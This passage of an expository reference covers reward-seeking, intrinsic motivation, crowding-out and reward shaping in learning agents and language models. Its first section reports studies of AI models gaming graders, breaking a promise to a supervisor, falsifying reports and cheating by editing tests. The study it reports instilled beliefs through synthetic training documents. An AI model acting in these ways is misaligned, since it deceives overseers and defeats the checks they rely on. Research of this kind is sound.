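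The first premise of the collapse argument therefore applies to active inference too, since its agents still optimise a number. Like curious agents, they differ from reward-driven agents because that number depends on what the agent already believes or is used to doing.

### Whether training by reward produces a wish for reward

The third claim, that an agent wants reward, has become a practical question for language models. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their answers. Højmark and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, call a model that tries to get high scores from the grader a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker will behave the same as a model that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

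Their test changes what a model believes about the grader. They write thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of code while the developer prefers the opposite style. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences exchanged. If f is a style, the measure is:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the developer doesn't − rate of f when the developer prefers f and the grader doesn't

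A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must conflict, because a model told only that the grader likes a style might infer that users like it too. The researchers instill the beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may infer that it is being tested. In one of their examples, a model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

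They applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader grew over the run. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and a fictional European law, changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives detailed results for an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it cannot complete a coding task without that tool. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

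| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version was therefore most honest when it believed the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

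Both versions were trained with reward, but only the later one depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. This supports keeping the second and third claims separate. Training with reward does not by itself make an agent want reward, although more training did in this case.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Averaged over three opposing authorities, the grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Cheating does not imply reward-seeking, because a model can learn a single trick without reasoning about graders. But the tricks these models had learned did not appear in the documents, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than those tricks.

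The method has some support from tests on models that the researchers had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified that authority, although a model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader in three of four evaluations. The main weakness of the o3 result is that it comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents could also change more about a model than its beliefs.

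To explain why training would have this effect, we need to know which traits it selects over the alternatives, as in replicator dynamics. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces "trait selection decomposition", a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests one such pressure, with the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. An example of this reference's own shows how this could happen. Suppose that each training episode multiplies by 1.1 the weight of every strategy that would have earned reward in it. Each habit earns reward in only one kind of task. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards, succeeds in every task but starts with a thousandth of a habit's weight. After 100 episodes of one task, reward-seeking and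 the habit that suits the task have grown equally, so the habit still has a thousand times the weight. If the 100 episodes are instead spread evenly over ten tasks, each habit earns reward in only ten episodes and grows to about 2.6 times its original weight. Reward-seeking earns reward in all 100, grows almost 14,000-fold, and ends up with about five times the weight of any one habit.

The arithmetic assumes that reward-seeking is a single strategy that carries over perfectly between tasks, and that habits don't carry over at all. Real models probably fall in between. An intention to do the task well would also carry over, and where the grader rewards good work, it would gain as much from a variety of tasks as reward-seeking does.

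Even a clear grader gap doesn't establish the model's motive. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward on the current task is only one of several similar goals a model might have, and that these goals carry different risks. Several of these motives could lead a model to side with the grader in a coding test, so telling them apart would require situations where pleasing the grader serves only some of them.

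## What happens when outside reward is added

People who expect payment for something they already enjoy may lose interest in it once the payment stops. In a free-choice experiment, the psychologist Edward Deci paid some college students to work on an interesting puzzle and paid others nothing. Afterwards, the unpaid students played with the puzzle significantly more than the paid ones and reported more interest in it. Other researchers found similar effects in high-school students doing verbal tasks and in preschool children drawing with new materials. Economists call this crowding-out, because the outside reward seems to displace the intrinsic motive.

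Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, also cite evidence from outside the laboratory. In programmes to help people lose weight, stop smoking or wear seat belts, participants offered rewards complied better at first but worse in the long run. But rewards can increase interest in tasks that people find dull to begin with.

### A bonus as bad news

Bénabou and Tirole explain crowding-out as a game between a principal, such as a manager, and an agent, such as a worker. The manager knows more about the task than the worker. If managers tend to offer bonuses for unpleasant tasks, a worker offered a bonus can infer that the task is probably unpleasant.

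Suppose finishing a task is worth 8 to the manager and 4 to the worker. The effort lowers the worker's payoff by 2 if the task is pleasant and by 6 if it is unpleasant. The two cases are equally likely, and only the manager knows which one applies. The worker has a private hint, perhaps a colleague's remark, that is right three times out of four. The manager can offer a bonus of 2, which is just enough to make an unpleasant task acceptable to the worker.

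In one equilibrium, the manager never offers a bonus for a pleasant task and offers a bonus for an unpleasant task two-thirds of the time. The worker always accepts if there is a bonus or the hint is good. With no bonus and a bad hint, the task is equally likely to be pleasant or unpleasant, so its expected cost is 4, the same as its value. The worker then accepts two-thirds of the time (this reference's own calculation).

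| Task | Offer | Worker accepts | Manager's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | No bonus | 92% | 7.3 |
| Pleasant | Bonus | 100% | 6 |
| Unpleasant | No bonus | 75% | 6 |
| Unpleasant | Bonus | 100% | 6 |
| Unpleasant | Bonus, then withdrawn | 0% | 0 |

While the bonus is on offer, it raises acceptance of the unpleasant task from 75% to 100%. But if a budget cut forces the manager to withdraw it before the worker starts, the worker now knows that the task's burden of 6 exceeds its value of 4, and refuses. The same worker would have accepted 75% of the time if the bonus had never been offered.

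This result depends on the worker's hint. A manager who knows that the task is unpleasant worries that the worker has heard so too, and therefore has more reason to offer a bonus. If the worker had no hint, the manager could predict the worker's response to every offer and would make the same offer whether or not the task was unpleasant, so the worker would learn nothing from the bonus.

One objection is that a worker who does the task will discover its cost anyway. Bénabou and Tirole reply that a discouraged worker may never try it, and that one attempt may not reveal the usual cost if the cost varies. If the uncertainty is about a long-term benefit, the worker may not learn the truth for years.

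The theory also predicts when crowding-out should not occur. Workers have no reason to take a bonus as bad news if the manager knows nothing that they don't, or if managers prefer to offer bonuses for attractive work. An unexpected reward given afterwards can even be good news, because the worker can infer from it that the manager valued the result.

Deci's experiment fits this explanation only if the students mistakenly treated payment as informative. An experimenter who pays some people and not others for the same puzzle reveals nothing about the puzzle, but people used to ordinary employers could plausibly think otherwise. Bénabou and Tirole also mention an older explanation, that rewards draw attention away from the activity and towards getting the reward. This fits evidence that people paid to solve problems choose easier ones.

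### Two rewards in one sum

A learning agent usually gets outside reward and an intrinsic bonus as a single sum:

total reward = outside reward + λ × intrinsic bonus

The designer chooses the weight λ. An agent that only maximises this sum has no beliefs about why the designer included either term, so it cannot infer from the outside reward that a task is unpleasant. If the designer removes the outside reward, the formula for the bonus stays the same.

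The agent could still appear to show crowding-out in a free-choice test. Suppose a designer gives a curious agent an outside reward for pressing the button that always lights the lamp. The presses use up its curiosity reward, so when the outside reward stops, it presses the button less than an agent that has never tried it. The cause is practice, which would have had the same effect without the outside reward.

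The outside reward and the intrinsic bonus can also conflict. Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors in each episode. The top corridor gives an outside reward of 10 and an intrinsic bonus of 2, while the bottom one gives 4 and 8.

| λ | Top corridor | Bottom corridor | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Top |
| 0.5 | 11 | 8 | Top |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | Either |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | Bottom |

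When λ is above 1, the policy that maximizes the sum gives up 6 units of outside reward in every episode. If the bonus is for novelty, this loss may be temporary. With λ = 2 and the top corridor's bonus unchanged, the agent returns to the top corridor once the bottom corridor's bonus falls below 5. But if something random in the bottom corridor keeps its bonus high, the agent stays there.

Setting λ to 0 makes the top corridor the best choice, but an agent that has never found the outside reward has nothing to guide it there. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both problems with Atari games. A novelty bonus greatly improved scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are hard to find, but lowered them in *James Bond*.

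### Bonuses that the agent pays back

One remedy is to choose extra rewards that cannot change which policy is best. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to do this with a potential, a number Φ(s) attached to each state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. An earlier experiment shows why the second term matters. A simulated bicycle earned reward for moving towards a goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles. If the potential rises by 1 for each metre closer to the goal and γ = 1, riding a metre closer earns 1 and riding back loses 1, so a full circle earns nothing. Over an episode, the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the starting potential. If the final potential is set to zero, the agent's actions cannot affect this total.

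Devlin and Kudenko proved that this kind of shaping also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when several agents learn together. Merrick and Shafi's motives, by contrast, can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

A curiosity bonus depends on the agent's history as well as its current state, so the 1999 result does not cover it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to such bonuses. The extended method gives the agent each bonus as usual, then subtracts the total at the last step of the episode. With λ = 2 and no discounting, the bottom corridor gives a bonus of 16 and the top one gives 4. The method subtracts the same amounts at the end, so the totals are again 4 and 10. With discounting, it has to subtract more than the original bonus to cancel one that arrived earlier. If γ = 0.9, it subtracts about 2.9 for a bonus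 of 1 received ten steps before the end.

The bonus can still help because an agent learns about immediate rewards sooner than distant penalties. It explores to get the bonus before learning that later penalties cancel it out. A perfect planner would ignore the bonus from the start because it would already account for those penalties.

A large deduction at the end of an episode can also mislead the agent into avoiding the end, which is often where the goal is. Forbes and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus. They also extend the method to allow earlier deductions, and call the result generalised reward matching. Any schedule preserves the best policy if it deducts every bonus exactly once, with the right discount, and never before the agent has received it. For example, the designer could deduct each bonus five steps later, or at the end if fewer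 than five steps remain. Deducting it immediately would also meet these conditions, but would leave no bonus at all.

The guarantee requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Bonuses based on past visit counts or prediction errors meet this condition, but those based on empowerment generally do not. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reward matching is also limited to tasks that end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a later method that changes the bonus only where it would alter the best choice. If the bonus would make an inferior action look best, the method lowers it until the action is inferior again.

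Even with these guarantees, an agent may not learn the best policy. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* describes an earlier experiment in which agents had simulated needs and earned reward for satisfying them. Solving the task was the best policy under this reward, but the agents had an easy action that reset their needs. They learned to use it and stopped solving the task.

### A game between two policies

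Chen and colleagues keep the bonus but limit how much outside reward it can cost. Their agent maximises the sum of both rewards, subject to the condition that it earn as much outside reward as the best policy for outside reward alone. They turn this condition into a game:

min over α of max over π of [J(π) + α × (J_E(π) − max over π_E of J_E(π_E))]

Here π is the policy trained on both rewards, and J(π) is its total return. J_E is the return from outside reward alone, and π_E is a second policy trained only on outside reward. α, which cannot be negative, weights the penalty for π earning less outside reward than π_E.

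When λ = 2, the bottom corridor has a total of 20 but falls short by 6 units of outside reward, so it is worth 20 − 6α. The top corridor is worth 14 for any α, so the agent prefers it when α is greater than 1.

Nobody knows the best possible outside return in advance, so the algorithm compares π with the current version of π_E. It raises α when π earns less outside reward than π_E and lowers it when π earns more. Early in training, π_E may not have found any reward, so the condition leaves π mostly free to explore. Once the agent finds outside reward, π has to earn more to meet the condition. In a small navigation task with a distracting corridor, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps and rose after about a million, when the agent had found the goal.

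Chen and colleagues tested the constrained method on 61 Atari games, using random network distillation as the bonus. They estimated the probability that each method would outscore an agent trained on outside reward alone. The probability was 0.49 for the ordinary sum of rewards and 0.65 for the constrained method. The constrained method also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring an agent whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule, which suggests that adjusting the balance to each game helped.

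In games where the bonus was already useful, the constrained method did about as well as the best version of the ordinary sum. With another curiosity reward, its gains were less consistent. Because the algorithm compares π with a policy that is still learning, it lacks the guarantee that reward matching has.

### Three bonuses in MiniGrid

In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) studied how a bonus changes an agent's behaviour, which higher scores do not show. They used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds where an agent earns reward only for completing a task, and more for doing it quickly. They mostly chose maps that an agent could learn without a bonus, so that they could compare behaviour with and without one.

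They tested three intrinsic rewards, each with and without reward matching:

- a count bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state
- an entropy bonus for choosing actions unpredictably
- a curiosity bonus for prediction error

With an agent that had no bonus, this made seven versions, and each trained ten times on each of five maps.

The bonuses helped most where the task required a sequence of steps. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one. Agents without a bonus failed to learn this in two of ten runs, while those with the count or curiosity bonus learned it in all ten. In the larger of two maps where the agent needs a key to reach the goal, only agents with the count bonus learned the task. They learned it in four runs without matching and six with it, but this difference is too small to show that matching helped.

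In FourRooms, where the goal and starting point move between episodes, every agent with a bonus earned less on average than the agent without one, except the agent that used the entropy bonus with matching. Many of the agents with a bonus kept exploring rooms instead of heading for the goal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which an agent pursues the bonus at the expense of the task.

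They also compared where trained agents spent their time. Their measure adds up the differences in the share of time spent in each grid square, so 0 means the shares are identical and 2 means no overlap. The table shows how far each version differed from the agent without a bonus, first without matching and then with it.

| Bonus | Small key map | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
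| Count | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43, 0.48 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.63 |

Matching brought behaviour closer to that of the agent without a bonus in only five of twelve cases. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees that the set of best policies is preserved, but not which one an agent will learn or how soon. The agent without a bonus was also a poor standard on some maps. In the small key map, the entropy bonus with matching moved the agent further from that standard but gave it a better route to the key.

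Matching helped most clearly in RedBlueDoors. With the entropy bonus alone, the agent went to the red door but seemed to ignore the blue one. With matching, it learned to open both, though it moved erratically. In FourRooms, matching made the curious agent's routes more like those of the agent without a bonus, but made the agent with the count bonus worse at finding the goal.

That last comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers tuned the bonus weights separately. In FourRooms, the count bonus had a weight of 1 without matching and 0.05 with it, so the difference may come from the weight. The length of training is also unclear, because the paper gives figures of 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million steps, while its other settings imply about 2 million. The length matters because the researchers suggest that longer training might bring the agents closer to the best policy.

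### Offering money to language models

Unlike a simple learning agent, a language model might infer from an offer of reward that a task is unpleasant, since it has learned from human writing that unpleasant jobs sometimes pay extra. In recent experiments, researchers have offered models money, but they did not test whether it crowds out intrinsic motivation.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, gave five models pairs of tasks and promised $1,000 for completing one of them. The models chose that task 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% without the promise. When the prompt described one task as probably too difficult and not worth the effort, they chose it 12.5% of the time. The promise also raised the models' reported motivation, but its effects on effort and quality varied between models.

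A rise in reported motivation does not rule out crowding-out. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, a bonus can make a worker more willing overall to do a task while making the task itself seem less attractive, and a single score cannot separate the two effects. Nahum and colleagues asked models how motivated they would be to do a similar task afterwards, but only when the models had been offered no reward.

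Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Effort* that promising payment had no detectable effect on the accuracy of 23 models. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. Accuracy was not very informative on the easiest tasks, because the models got every addition problem right without an incentive. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similarly small effect on choices involving risk. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered a GPT model's consistency score by 0.004, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent.

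In a direct test, an experimenter would promise a model payment for one type of task, withdraw the promise, and then let the model choose what to do next. The experimenter would compare that choice with the choice of a model that had done the same work without any promise. The offer and the later choice would have to be in the same conversation, unless the experimenter trained the model on the offer, because a model's parameters do not normally change between conversations. The experimenter could also vary whether the person offering the money knows what the task is like. If the model is drawing the inference that Bénabou and Tirole describe, its interest should fall more when that person knows.
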